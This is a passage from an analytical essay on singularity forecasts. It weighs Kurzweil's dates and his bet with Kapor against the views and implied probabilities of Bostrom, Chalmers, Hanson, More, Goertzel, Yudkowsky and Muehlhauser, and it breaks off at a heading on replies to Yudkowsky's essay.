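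In his 2005 book, according to AI Impacts, Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected researchers to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain. He argued that brain-scanning resolution and the size of brain databases were doubling every year, and that working models followed soon after the data. The neuroscientist David Linden replied that Kurzweil was confusing collecting data with understanding it. Biologists can sequence genomes far faster than before, but their understanding of what genes do has grown much more slowly.

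Kurzweil answered Allen in the same magazine with *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011). He compared his law to the laws of thermodynamics, which predict how a gas behaves even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He also argued that software can improve quickly, citing a planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. He argued that the brain's design can't be as complex as Allen thought, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes.

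The planning example shows that algorithms can improve very fast when researchers already know exactly what problem they want to solve. It is weaker evidence about building a mind, where much of the difficulty is working out what to build. The genome argument has a similar gap, since a short set of instructions can produce something that takes a very long time to understand.

Later events weakened both sides of this argument. The systems that Kurzweil cites in 2024 as steps towards general intelligence, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, are neural networks that learned from large amounts of data. Their developers needed neither the complete theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary nor the detailed copy of the brain on which Kurzweil had based his timetable for software. If machines reach human level by 2029, that would be a reason to take Kurzweil's forecasts seriously, but it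 would not confirm his argument, because he would have been largely wrong about the method.

### The wager with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil publicly bet on his 2029 date against Mitchell Kapor, the software entrepreneur who founded Lotus. Kapor predicted in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) that no computer would have passed the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

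The rules are much stricter than those of most Turing tests. As Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, explains, three judges each spend two hours chatting by text with each of four candidates, one computer and three people. That makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. The computer must then pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

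A committee with one member for each side and a neutral third member chooses the judges and sets the detailed procedure. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the Turing test before the end of 2029.

Kurzweil has not tried to win on an easier test. In 2014 the organisers of another contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking, posted a transcript of his own conversation with it, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

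Accepting a bet at even stakes shows only that a person's credence is above 50%. If each man risks $10,000, Kurzweil's expected gain is positive whenever his probability of winning is above one half, so he should accept whether he is 55% or 99% sure. To show a credence of 90%, he would have had to risk $9 for every $1 of Kapor's. Even the inference that his credence was above 50% is loose, because the winnings go to charity and the bet brought both men publicity.

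The bet also concerns a narrower event than human-level AI. A computer could do most intellectual work as well as people and still fail to imitate a person for two hours, perhaps because nobody had trained it to do so. The bet does not cover the merger Kurzweil predicts for 2045. In September 2025, forecasters answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the online forecasting platform Metaculus, gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. As a group, they thought he would probably win but were not highly confident.

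### His record of predictions

Kurzweil often cites his record to support his forecasts. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that in 2010 he rated his predictions 86% accurate, and suggests that this may explain his "quiet confidence" in predictions that seem outrageous. It adds that some independent estimates are much lower.

The 86% refers to 147 predictions, a total that Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* also reports. Most of the attention has gone to those Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009. He graded all 147 himself, counting 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, meaning they came true a year or two late. Together these make 127 out of 147, or 86%. He counted another 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong.

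Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent check in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated a little over 40% as true or weakly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the book's forecasts for 2019, volunteers rated only about a quarter as true or weakly true and about half as plainly false.

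Some of this gap comes from the scoring. Kurzweil gave himself credit for predictions that came true slightly late, while Armstrong's volunteers judged whether a statement was true in the year he had named. Many of the predictions are also vague. A generous judge might accept a prediction that a technology will be "common" if a few million people use it, but a strict one might require a majority. The science journalist John Rennie complained in *IEEE Spectrum* that Kurzweil's wording often gave him this kind of leeway. Independent volunteers can be too harsh, but they have less reason than the forecaster to favour one reading.

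Even the 86% accuracy rate would not justify high confidence in 2045. If 86% of a person's predictions come true and nothing distinguishes a new one from the rest, the new one warrants 86% confidence, which is below 90%. The singularity is also much harder to predict than most of the items on the list. Kurzweil made those predictions about ten years ahead, and many concerned the price or capacity of computers, which were already following a clear trend. He published the 2045 forecast in 2005, forty years ahead, and it concerns an event without precedent. His forecasts for 2019 were less accurate than those for 2009, which suggests that his accuracy falls as the period gets longer.

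Other forecasters have come to view his 2029 forecast more favorably than this record might suggest. Kurzweil recalls that many observers in 1999 thought a machine would never pass the Turing test. By May 2022 the Metaculus consensus agreed with his date, and it later moved as early as 2026, which he joked put him in the "slow-timelines camp". This agreement shows that his date was no longer extreme, though not that it is correct.

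### How confident he is

Kurzweil appears not to have published a numerical probability for a singularity by 2045 or 2050. In 2005 he wrote "I set the date for the Singularity", which sounds more like a decision than an estimate. In 2024 he told Science Friday "I'm sticking with that prediction" about 2045, and said human-level AI would probably come sooner than 2029. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports that he stood by both dates in another interview about his new book.

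The 2024 book mixes unqualified statements with more tentative ones. Kurzweil writes that babies born today will be just finishing college "when the Singularity happens", and that progress has "kept on schedule". But he also writes that long-term trends "suggest" a singularity around 2045, and that he remains "optimistic" about 2029. People don't normally use "suggest" or "optimistic" for something they consider 95% certain.

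Kurzweil comes close to giving a probability once, when he tells readers that they are "probably closer to the Singularity" than to the release of his 1999 book. For someone reading in mid-2024, about 25 years after that release, this is true only if the singularity comes before about 2050. Later readers are further from 1999, which makes the claim more likely to be true for them, so "probably" must express some doubt about when the singularity will come. Taken literally, the remark commits him only to a better-than-even chance by 2050. But he makes it in passing, and his readiness to name a year suggests he is much more confident than that.

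Kurzweil doesn't attach an explicit survival condition to 2045 either. He comes closest in the 2024 introduction, where he writes that if people meet the challenges of the new technologies, they will transform life for the better by 2045, but if they fail, "our very survival is in question". As worded, the condition applies to a good outcome, not to whether the singularity arrives. He names a devastating pandemic and self-replicating machines as possible catastrophes, and he thinks there are promising ways to reduce the risk.

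Kurzweil gives little weight to smaller setbacks. In the 2005 appendix, he described recessions, including the Great Depression, as weak cycles on top of exponential growth. After each one, the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been. If computing recovers in the same way, an ordinary crisis should hardly change the date. A disaster that ended advanced science would be different, because nobody would be left to continue the trend.

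It is therefore fair to call Kurzweil highly confident, judging by how he speaks, but not to present this as a figure he gave. It is harder to call him nearly certain without adding the condition that civilisation survives. A person who is 95% sure of a singularity by 2050 whatever happens has only 5% left for catastrophes that would prevent it, delays past 2050 and errors in the theory combined. Kurzweil takes catastrophe seriously and gives it a chapter, "Peril", in the 2024 book. His confidence makes more sense as a belief about what will happen if civilisation avoids such a disaster, although he hasn't stated it that way.

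## Bostrom, Chalmers, Hanson, More and Goertzel

### IEEE Spectrum's special report of 2008

In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity, with a chart, *Who's who in the singularity* (2008), that colour-coded prominent people by their views. The chart showed the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then head of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in green, meaning a "true believer" who thinks the singularity will happen within 30 years. Yet the magazine also quoted him as giving less than a 50% probability to superintelligence by 2033.

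Bostrom pointed out the mismatch in an online comment. He accepted the quotation but not the label. He also disowned a remark that the magazine had presented as his central argument, that people would one day kick themselves for not having brought the singularity about sooner. Strictly speaking, the label and the quotation can both be true, since someone could give superintelligence a 45% chance by 2033 and a 55% chance by 2038, thirty years from 2008. But few readers would take "true believer" to mean someone who thinks the event only slightly more likely than not.

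Vinge received similar treatment in the special report. The science journalist John Horgan wrote that, according to Vinge, the singularity would happen no later than 2030. Horgan left out the doubt and the survival condition that Vinge had expressed in his own article in the same issue.

The magazine also asked well-known scientists and technologists for their views. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity, and compared it to the domed cities and jet-packs promised in his childhood. Gordon Moore, who formulated Moore's law, thought it unlikely "at least for a long time", though he said he didn't know why he felt that way. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought it might happen someday but doubted it would in the next couple of centuries. But the computer designer Gordon Bell basically supported the idea, and John Casti, who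 builds simulations of complex systems, thought the only real issue was the time frame.

None of these answers included a probability, and some depended on the definition. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm, said a singularity would "never happen" if it meant machines designing better machines in a runaway process. But he also expected people to build machines more intelligent than humans, perhaps quickly, which a chart listing him as an unbeliever would not show.

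The sceptics could sound as certain as the people they criticised. First Things' *Singularity Watch* quotes "Because we all know it's wrong" as the magazine's reason for rejecting Kurzweil's view that some people alive today will live indefinitely.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann gave a fuller argument in *Singular Simplicity* (2008). He first disputed that technological change has been speeding up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change, apart from computers and the birth-control pill. He attributed the steep rise in productivity since 1750 to capitalism, and denied that new markets and a finer division of labour amount to technological progress.

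Nordmann also argued that even a real acceleration would not justify extending the curve. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts extended the trend and concluded that brain interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that they had ignored the real limit, the great concentration a user needed to send each bit. To remove that limit, scientists would need to know far more about how particular thoughts correspond to processes in the brain.

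Nordmann's comparison with his grandmother is weak evidence, because the result depends on which inventions one includes and how much weight each gets. His point about extrapolation is stronger, and it counts against Kurzweil's way of setting a date. It has less force against an intelligence explosion, which depends on whether machines can improve machines, a question Nordmann hardly discusses. Bostrom had also limited his own use of trends ten years earlier.

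### Nick Bostrom

Bostrom built his 1998 case for early superintelligence from estimates of hardware, software and the step beyond human level. For the hardware, he calculated an upper limit on the brain's processing power by assuming that a computer would have to simulate every neuron:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal ≈ 10¹⁷ operations per second.

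As a lower limit for the brain's computing power, Bostrom took Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second, which assumes that a program can replace groups of about 1,000 neurons with code that needs far less computation. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. When the best machine would match a brain then depended on how quickly computing power doubled.

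| Operations per second needed | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2015 | 2024 |

Bostrom thought AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for machines of this kind, because the first ones would go to better-funded users.

Bostrom proposed creating the software by copying the brain's learning methods. He argued that the brain may need only a few learning rules and fairly little inborn structure. In one experiment, researchers rerouted visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and that area became sensitive to visual features. If brain tissue is this flexible, scientists might not have to work out a separate design for every mental ability. Bostrom made what he called "a wild guess" that they would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012.

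He expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI fairly soon. Faster chips would make the same program think faster, and once one machine had mastered a field, others could copy its skill without repeating the training.

These steps make superintelligence by 2033 look possible, but Bostrom had doubts about several of them. He thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, and that anyone forecasting further ahead would have to accept a wider range of dates. The only claim he was willing to make "pretty confidently" was that people would choose to build superintelligence if they could, which doesn't help to predict when they will.

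The hardware part of the forecast held up. In 2005 he noted that an IBM supercomputer had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, well above the lower estimate, but that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In March 2008 he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, because someone could also make a case against. All things considered, he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033, and he stressed that it was very uncertain whether it would happen at all.

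This figure doesn't determine his credence for 2050, because it doesn't show how much of the remaining probability he gave to the years just after 2033. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses a survey in which the typical expert gave human-level AI a 90% chance by 2075, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Bostrom thought that a 10% chance of no human-level AI by 2075 was too low, so his own credence for 2075 was below 90%, even on that assumption. He must have given superintelligence by 2050 less than 90% as well, because it is a harder achievement with an earlier deadline.

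He was still cautious three years later in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), where he called it credible that human-level AI would arrive within "a small number of decades", with great uncertainty in both directions. Someone who was 90% sure would normally put it more strongly.

Bostrom may have thought a singularity less likely than superintelligence, because a singularity in the strict sense requires an unpredictable future, and he doubted that the future would be unpredictable. In 1998 comments on Vinge, he separated the singularity into three claims: very rapid progress, the arrival of superintelligence, and unpredictability. He was "not at all sure" that the third would hold even if the first two did. He thought people could already predict that a superintelligence would spread through space at a large fraction of the speed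 of light, and that its creators' values would largely determine what it did there.

Gareth John, writing for the IEET in 2016, nevertheless cited Bostrom's Oxford institute as an example of a new field based partly on the assumption that the singularity would occur in line with Kurzweil's predictions. But an institute can study an event because it would matter enormously, even if its founder thinks it unlikely to happen soon. Bostrom thought superintelligence by 2033 less likely than not, but he wrote in his 2008 note that people should take the possibility seriously because of considerations like those in his 1998 paper.

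### David Chalmers

Bostrom was assembling evidence about dates. Chalmers was mainly interested in whether superintelligence would follow from human-level AI at all. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++, his term for superintelligence. Every line carries the qualification "absent defeaters".

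The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Chalmers argues that they will probably use an extendible method, one they can improve to get a more intelligent result. Programming and machine learning are extendible because a better program or learning process can produce a more capable system. Ordinary human reproduction isn't extendible, since parents can't have more intelligent children simply by reproducing better. If the method is extendible, improving it should lead from AI to AI+. In the third premise, the process repeats with a more capable designer at each stage. This also requires gains in intelligence to keep producing comparable gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

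David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, rejects this kind of growth assumption. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he argues that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives enough reason to believe that self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. If he is right, human-level AI might arrive by 2050 and then improve slowly. Someone who accepts his objection could still be highly confident of human-level AI, but would have to be less confident of a singularity.

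The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and complained in a piece for the IEET that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. In the published paper, Chalmers partly answers this complaint by defining each level relative to human intelligence. Pigliucci was also unimpressed that the premises and the conclusion all held only if nothing got in the way.

The word "soon" in the argument can make Chalmers sound closer to Kurzweil than he is. By "before long" he means within centuries. That sets only a latest date, so the premise is compatible with an arrival by 2050 but doesn't predict one. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) therefore went too far when he inferred from this time frame that superintelligence might be likely but was "not coming within our lifetimes" unless people found ways to live much longer.

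A philosopher could be 95% sure that superintelligence will arrive by 2300, absent defeaters, and give it a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving by 2050. Chalmers's argument is consistent with any of these figures. Because "absent defeaters" excludes more than disasters, his credence could be lower if we assume only that humanity survives. The argument therefore doesn't show that he has high confidence in a singularity by 2050, and its conclusion could be correct even if no singularity happens this century.

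### Robin Hanson and the 1998 comments on Vinge

Robin Hanson, the economist who pressed Vinge on the Extropians mailing list in 1998, also collected written comments on Vinge's idea and posted them on his website. About a dozen people contributed, many of them transhumanists, and they disagreed about almost everything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was the most certain. He wrote that the singularity would happen and that people could not avoid it, unless a species destroyed itself first, for example through nuclear war. But he also wrote that he didn't know when it would come.

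The novelist David Brin also believed in "the high likelihood of a coming singularity", because he found the alternative "too awful to accept". He thought weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save civilisation. Although this is a good reason to hope for a singularity, it is weak evidence that one will come. It does affect forecasts that assume civilisation survives, because if survival requires becoming much wiser, then something like Brin's singularity has happened in most of the worlds where civilisation survives. Brin didn't say how soon it would happen.

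Other contributors were more doubtful. The physicist Michael Nielsen thought it "highly questionable" that machines would dominate every important area of human life within a few decades. Alexander Chislenko, a transhumanist who worked on AI, no longer expected a single point at which development would speed up without limit. He observed that forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is growing fastest at the time, and had done so with population, energy use and space travel before computing. The writer Damien Broderick reported that some scientists expected the event around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020. He called this "a profoundly suspect suggestion" because it resembled religious prophecy.

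Hanson's own comment attacked the assumption that smarter designers produce even smarter ones at an ever-increasing rate. Suppose an engineer can make herself 1% smarter, and each further 1% is equally hard. Her intelligence then reaches infinity in a finite time, as computing speed does in Chalmers's speed explosion. Hanson replied that people normally make the easiest improvements first, so later ones get harder. Computers had made engineers far more productive for decades, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because chips had also become harder to design. Average IQ scores had risen greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate.

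He made a similar point about the economy. If machines let people do certain calculations in half the time, the cost of those calculations falls once and output jumps once. Output would grow faster from then on only if each improvement made the next one easier by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further improvements.

Hanson nevertheless expects an enormous change. He thinks economic growth has sped up sharply at least twice, with farming and with the industrial revolution. He extrapolates from these jumps to a third, which would make the economy grow 60 to 250 times as fast. If the world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, it would then double every three weeks to three months. Two past jumps are very little evidence for the size of a third, and weaker evidence still for its date.

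Hanson thinks the most likely cause of a singularity is brain emulation, in which a computer runs a detailed copy of a particular human brain. Factories can make computers quickly, while human workers take about twenty years to grow up and train, so population growth would no longer limit the economy. He told IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that an economy of emulated workers might double every month. Humans would have to retire, but they would own most of the capital and collectively become rich very fast.

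In the same interview, Hanson expected computers as capable as the brain "within a century or so" (by around 2117) if people achieve brain emulation, and in two to four centuries (2217 to 2417) if they don't. Someone 90% sure of human-level AI by 2050 would hardly put it this way. Suppose Hanson gave brain emulation a 70% chance of ever working, and a one-in-three chance of arriving by 2050 if it does. His credence in human-level AI by 2050 would then be about 23%, plus a little for other routes. He might have chosen different numbers, but only extreme ones would bring the total near 90%.

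A survival condition doesn't change Hanson's forecast much, because most of the delay comes from the difficulty of the technology, not from possible wars and disasters. He also rejects the part of the definition that says nobody can foresee what comes after. In 1998 he asked Vinge to disown the image of an "opaque wall" across the future, arguing that our view of later events fades "into a fog of possibilities, as usual". His later book *The Age of Em* describes the society he expects emulations to create. Hanson takes radical change very seriously, but his published dates imply that his credence in a singularity by 2050 is well below high confidence.

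### Max More

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of modern transhumanism, also contributed to Hanson's collection. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He had no doubt that human-level AI would come eventually, but he questioned whether superintelligence would follow quickly, because humans already have human-level intelligence and have not made themselves much smarter. He added that even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies to change the world.

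He had softened this position slightly by 2002, when Kurzweil interviewed him. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More and Kurzweil (2002) discuss three meanings of "singularity". Two are close to the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion. In the third, technology transforms the human condition rapidly but continuously, and people may become "posthuman" in stages. More now called this a kind of singularity, because it would be very brief by historical standards and people today would probably find much of the result incomprehensible.

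Max More considered a singularity of the third kind "highly likely" but not inevitable. He thought some people might destroy humanity with biological weapons, or a culture that valued stability might turn against the technology. He placed the event no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, and his best guess was around the middle of the century. He said he would be surprised if people were not well into it by 2100.

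If his best guess of about 2050 was a median, he gave the singularity roughly a 50% chance of happening by then. His credence could have been somewhat higher if he meant the single most likely year, but he used the word "probably" even for 2100, which is hard to reconcile with 90% by 2050. Assuming that no catastrophe prevents the singularity would raise the figure only moderately. If he was at 50% and saw a 20% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050, his credence given no catastrophe was 0.50/0.80, or about 63%. To reach 90%, he would have needed to put the chance of catastrophe at 44%, and someone that pessimistic would be unlikely to call a posthuman future highly likely.

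More and Kurzweil disagreed mainly about how far society can slow technology down. More accepted that computers would probably match the brain's raw power by about 2030, but he wasn't convinced that superhuman intelligence would immediately follow. He thought forecasters paid too little attention to economics, politics and culture. Businesses had used computers for decades, for example, but the effect on productivity became clear only in the mid-1990s, after companies had reorganised their work around them.

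Kurzweil replied that two world wars and the Cold War had hardly affected the underlying trends, and that halting progress was "essentially impossible". He thought his laws implied at least a surge in the first half of the century. The two men were therefore discussing the same event, and More, who allowed for delays, gave a range of eighty years. More's example supports his caution, because computing power can stay on trend while its effects on human life arrive decades late.

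More also worried about how certainty would affect people. He feared that some would treat the singularity as a form of salvation, especially if they thought of it as an inevitable event on a particular date that other people would bring about. He called them "Passive Singularitarians" and said he already knew of advocates of longer life who neglected diet and exercise because they trusted medicine to cure ageing in time. Outsiders attribute this attitude to transhumanists. More, a leading transhumanist, warned against it, but his warning also shows that he had met people who held it.

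Martine Rothblatt, another prominent transhumanist and the founder of the Terasem Movement, was vaguer about timing. When IEEE Spectrum asked her when computers would be as capable as the brain, she answered "In the 21st century," which could mean before or after 2050.

### Ben Goertzel

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel helped popularise the term "AGI" and has spent much of his career trying to build an AGI. The transhumanist writer George Dvorsky counts him among the important singularity thinkers whom the public overlooks because of Kurzweil's fame. In *There's More to Singularity Studies Than Kurzweil*, Dvorsky (2010) complained that Kurzweil had gained an "unwarranted ownership" of the term "singularity", although many others had worked on the subject and some had an entirely different vision.

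Goertzel has given a range of 2020 to 2100 for the singularity and much earlier dates for human-level AI. In 2024, for instance, he said it seemed quite plausible that human-level AI would arrive within three to eight years (2027 to 2032). He thought radically superhuman AI could follow within a few years.

Goertzel's range and his shorter forecast suggest very different probabilities of a singularity by 2050. If he spread his probability evenly between 2020 and 2100, he would put the chance at about 38%. If he put most of it near the beginning, the figure could be above 90%. The 2024 statement supports the higher figure, since superhuman AI in the mid-2030s would have about fifteen years to transform human affairs. But "quite plausible" could describe a 40% chance, and Goertzel was describing what could follow human-level AI, which is a weaker claim than a prediction.

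Goertzel's work as a developer gives him detailed knowledge of the technical problems but also a reason to be optimistic, because few people devote a career to a project they expect to fail. Given his short dates, he is more likely than Bostrom, Hanson or More to be highly confident that, if humanity survives, a singularity will come before 2050. The dates don't establish that he is, because he could expect human-level AI by 2032 and still think there is a one-in-four chance that the larger transformation will come after 2050.

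## Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. When he was young, Yudkowsky named early dates for a singularity, but he gradually stopped doing so. By 2013 the institute's director was arguing that nobody had good grounds for confidence about the timing.

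### Yudkowsky's early dates

In 1998 Yudkowsky told Hanson that a singularity was unavoidable but that he didn't know when it would come. A year later, aged nineteen, he gave a date: "The most realistic estimate for a seed AI transcendence is 2020." By a seed AI he meant a program that could improve its own design until it became superintelligent. In the same sentence he predicted "nanowar", a war fought with molecular machines, before 2015. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attributes this forecast to "a certain teenaged futurist" and admits that it was wrong. He also remembers spray-painting "Singularity 2005" on a T-shirt at a science fiction convention.

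The year on the T-shirt, 2020, was a target. Yudkowsky had read Moravec's *Mind Children* at twelve, and he recalls wanting to build superintelligence sooner than Moravec's hardware estimate implied, because people were dying for lack of it. He doesn't explain how he chose 2020. But he includes his younger self among those who tried to predict when AI would arrive by comparing computers with brains, so hardware trends probably played a part.

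Yudkowsky attached no probability to his 1999 forecast, and he says that almost nobody in his circle used probabilities at the time. He could have called a year "most realistic" while giving it only a modest chance. He also expected the war to come before the AI. If he thought the war could wreck civilisation, his 2020 date assumed that civilisation would avoid or survive it, and he was less confident overall of a singularity by then than his wording suggests.

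Looking back, Yudkowsky maintains that, for all anyone knew in 1999, a determined effort might have produced human-level AI by 2005. He thinks his mistake was to treat Moravec's estimate as relevant at all, when the correct answer was "I don't know."

By 2009 he was giving a very wide range. In an online conversation with Scott Aaronson, which MIRI later quoted, Yudkowsky thought it "pretty obvious" that people would build a self-improving AI within one to ten decades (2019 to 2109), and that it would become superintelligent. Aaronson agreed that this was possible in principle but thought a few thousand years was a more reasonable estimate. If Yudkowsky considered every year in his range equally likely, he gave superintelligence about a 34% chance by 2050. If he thought it was as likely to take 10 to 20 years as 20 to 40, and so on for each doubling, he gave it about 61%, which is still not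 close to 90%.

### What the institute published in 2012 and 2013

Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, and his colleague Anna Salamon reviewed the evidence in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), a chapter for an academic book. They argued that there was "a substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100, and "a good chance" that vastly superhuman AI would follow. Someone could call a 30% chance substantial, and 2100 is fifty years after the date people attribute to futurists. They also warned that anyone with a gut feeling about when AI would arrive was probably wrong.

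They thought the timing of one route, copying a particular brain into a computer, might be easier to predict because it depends largely on better microscopes and larger simulations. But in 2013 Muehlhauser pointed out that nobody had yet done this even for a tiny worm, and that neuroscience would also have to advance a great deal.

Muehlhauser put numbers on this uncertainty in *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), an article for MIRI. He considered it unreasonable to be 70% confident that human-level AI would arrive within 30 years, by 2043, and equally unreasonable to be 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. Someone who gave it less than a 70% chance by 2043 but a 90% chance by 2050 would have to assign more than 20 percentage points to the seven years between. High confidence in a singularity by 2050 would be even harder to justify.

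One of his reasons was that AI probably needs new mathematical ideas, and it is very hard to predict when those will come. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert reportedly ranked three open problems by how soon he expected solutions. Mathematicians solved the problem he expected to take longest only a few years later. They solved the middle one in 1994, and the one he expected to be solved first, the Riemann hypothesis, was still open when Muehlhauser wrote.

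Muehlhauser thought that extrapolating trends could sometimes work. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked 43 participants when a program would beat the human world champion. Only one guessed the right year, 1997, and 28 guessed a later year. Kurzweil was almost exactly right by extending the trend in chess performance. This worked because chess programs had improved steadily for two decades on a measure that also defined the goal. Muehlhauser knew of no similar measure for AI, on which a particular score would show that it had reached human level.

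He also wrote that a race between governments or a breakthrough in neuroscience could speed up progress, while the end of Moore's law, a collapse of society, or a decision not to build such machines could slow it down. Since he included collapse, his 70% limit seems to apply to unconditional forecasts. Assuming that civilisation survives would raise the limit, but someone at 70% would have to put the chance of collapse at 22% to reach 90%. Muehlhauser acknowledged that he had not explained in detail how he chose his limits, so they are best read as his considered judgement. Even so, the head of an institute devoted to the singularity was telling readers not to be confident that AI would come soon.

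### Yudkowsky's argument against timing AI by hardware

A few years later Yudkowsky had even given up the word "singularity". He told Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that it had collected too many incompatible meanings. The only threshold he cared about was the point at which AI software becomes capable of strong self-improvement. He said that no graph shows how close researchers are to that threshold, so nobody can know whether it is near or far.

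He developed this argument in the 2021 essay, written mostly as imaginary conversations with people who had tried to predict when AI would arrive from facts about biology. The table gives the estimates as he presents them.

| Forecaster | Quantity taken from biology | Conclusion | Yudkowsky's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations per second to run a brain | Human-level AI around 2010 | Supercomputers reached this speed in 2008, but researchers didn't know how to build a mind with it |
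| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second to run a brain | A $1,000 computer matches one brain in 2023 and ten billion brains in 2049 | Human-level machines would speed up research and break the trend |
| An anonymous internet user, about 2006 | 10⁴³ operations by all the brains in human evolutionary history | Human-level AI is a long way off | Engineers can find designs far more efficiently than evolution did |
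| Open Philanthropy, 2020 | Computation to train a neural network the size of a brain | A 50% year of about 2050 | Researchers will find methods that use computing power differently |

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that AI becomes possible when the available computing power reaches the amount researchers need to build it. Available power rises over time, and the amount needed falls as researchers learn more about building minds. Forecasters can estimate the growth in available power fairly well, but they don't know how much power is needed now or how fast that amount is falling.

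The imaginary Moravec in the essay replies that errors hardly matter, since even a thousandfold error moves the date by only ten years. This is a good reply if the error is small, but at the same rate a ten-billionfold error moves the date by about 33 years. Yudkowsky doubts that forecasters can use the brain to estimate even roughly how much computing power a machine will need. He compares computation with energy: a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines use energy very differently from brains, and he expects them to use computation just as differently.

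At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil whether machines that thought thousands of times faster than people wouldn't improve computers much faster than Moore's law predicts. Kurzweil answered that their faster research was what would keep Moore's law on track. Yudkowsky found this unconvincing, because researchers thinking at human speed had produced the trend. Kurzweil's answer would work if the problems got harder at the same rate as the researchers got faster, but that would be a remarkable coincidence.

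In her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, Ajeya Cotra tried to allow for new ideas by assuming that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a task every two to three years. Yudkowsky pointed out that this implies a gain of roughly fifty times over fifteen years, so the methods of 2006 should match the best systems of 2021 when given fifty times the computing power. He thought this was plainly false, since in 2006 researchers could not get useful results from very deep neural networks however much computing power they had. He also noted that the report placed AI thirty years away, as Charles Platt had said such forecasts always do.

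### Why a failed method doesn't imply a late date

Yudkowsky argues that the many premature predictions of AI don't show that it must be far off. If brain comparisons contain almost no information about when AI will arrive, then discarding them leaves both early and late dates possible. He points out that some people thought powered flight and nuclear weapons were fifty years away when they were two years away, while others had expected them decades too soon.

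He also denies that greater uncertainty always means a later date. Giving human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 50,000 years may look modest because it spreads the probability widely, but it usually implies about 99% confidence that human-level AI will not arrive in the next thousand years. Someone who rules out a singularity before 2050 therefore needs evidence as much as someone who is sure of one.

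Yudkowsky's position is not entirely consistent at first. He calls Open Philanthropy's calculation irrelevant, but he also says it predictably gives too late a date. The character who speaks for Open Philanthropy in the essay objects that a calculation with no information about the date can't be wrong in a known direction. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this and separates the two claims. He thinks the method reveals very little, and he has other grounds for thinking the date is too late. The second claim depends on his intuition about the pace of research, which is hard for others to check.

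### Replies to the essay

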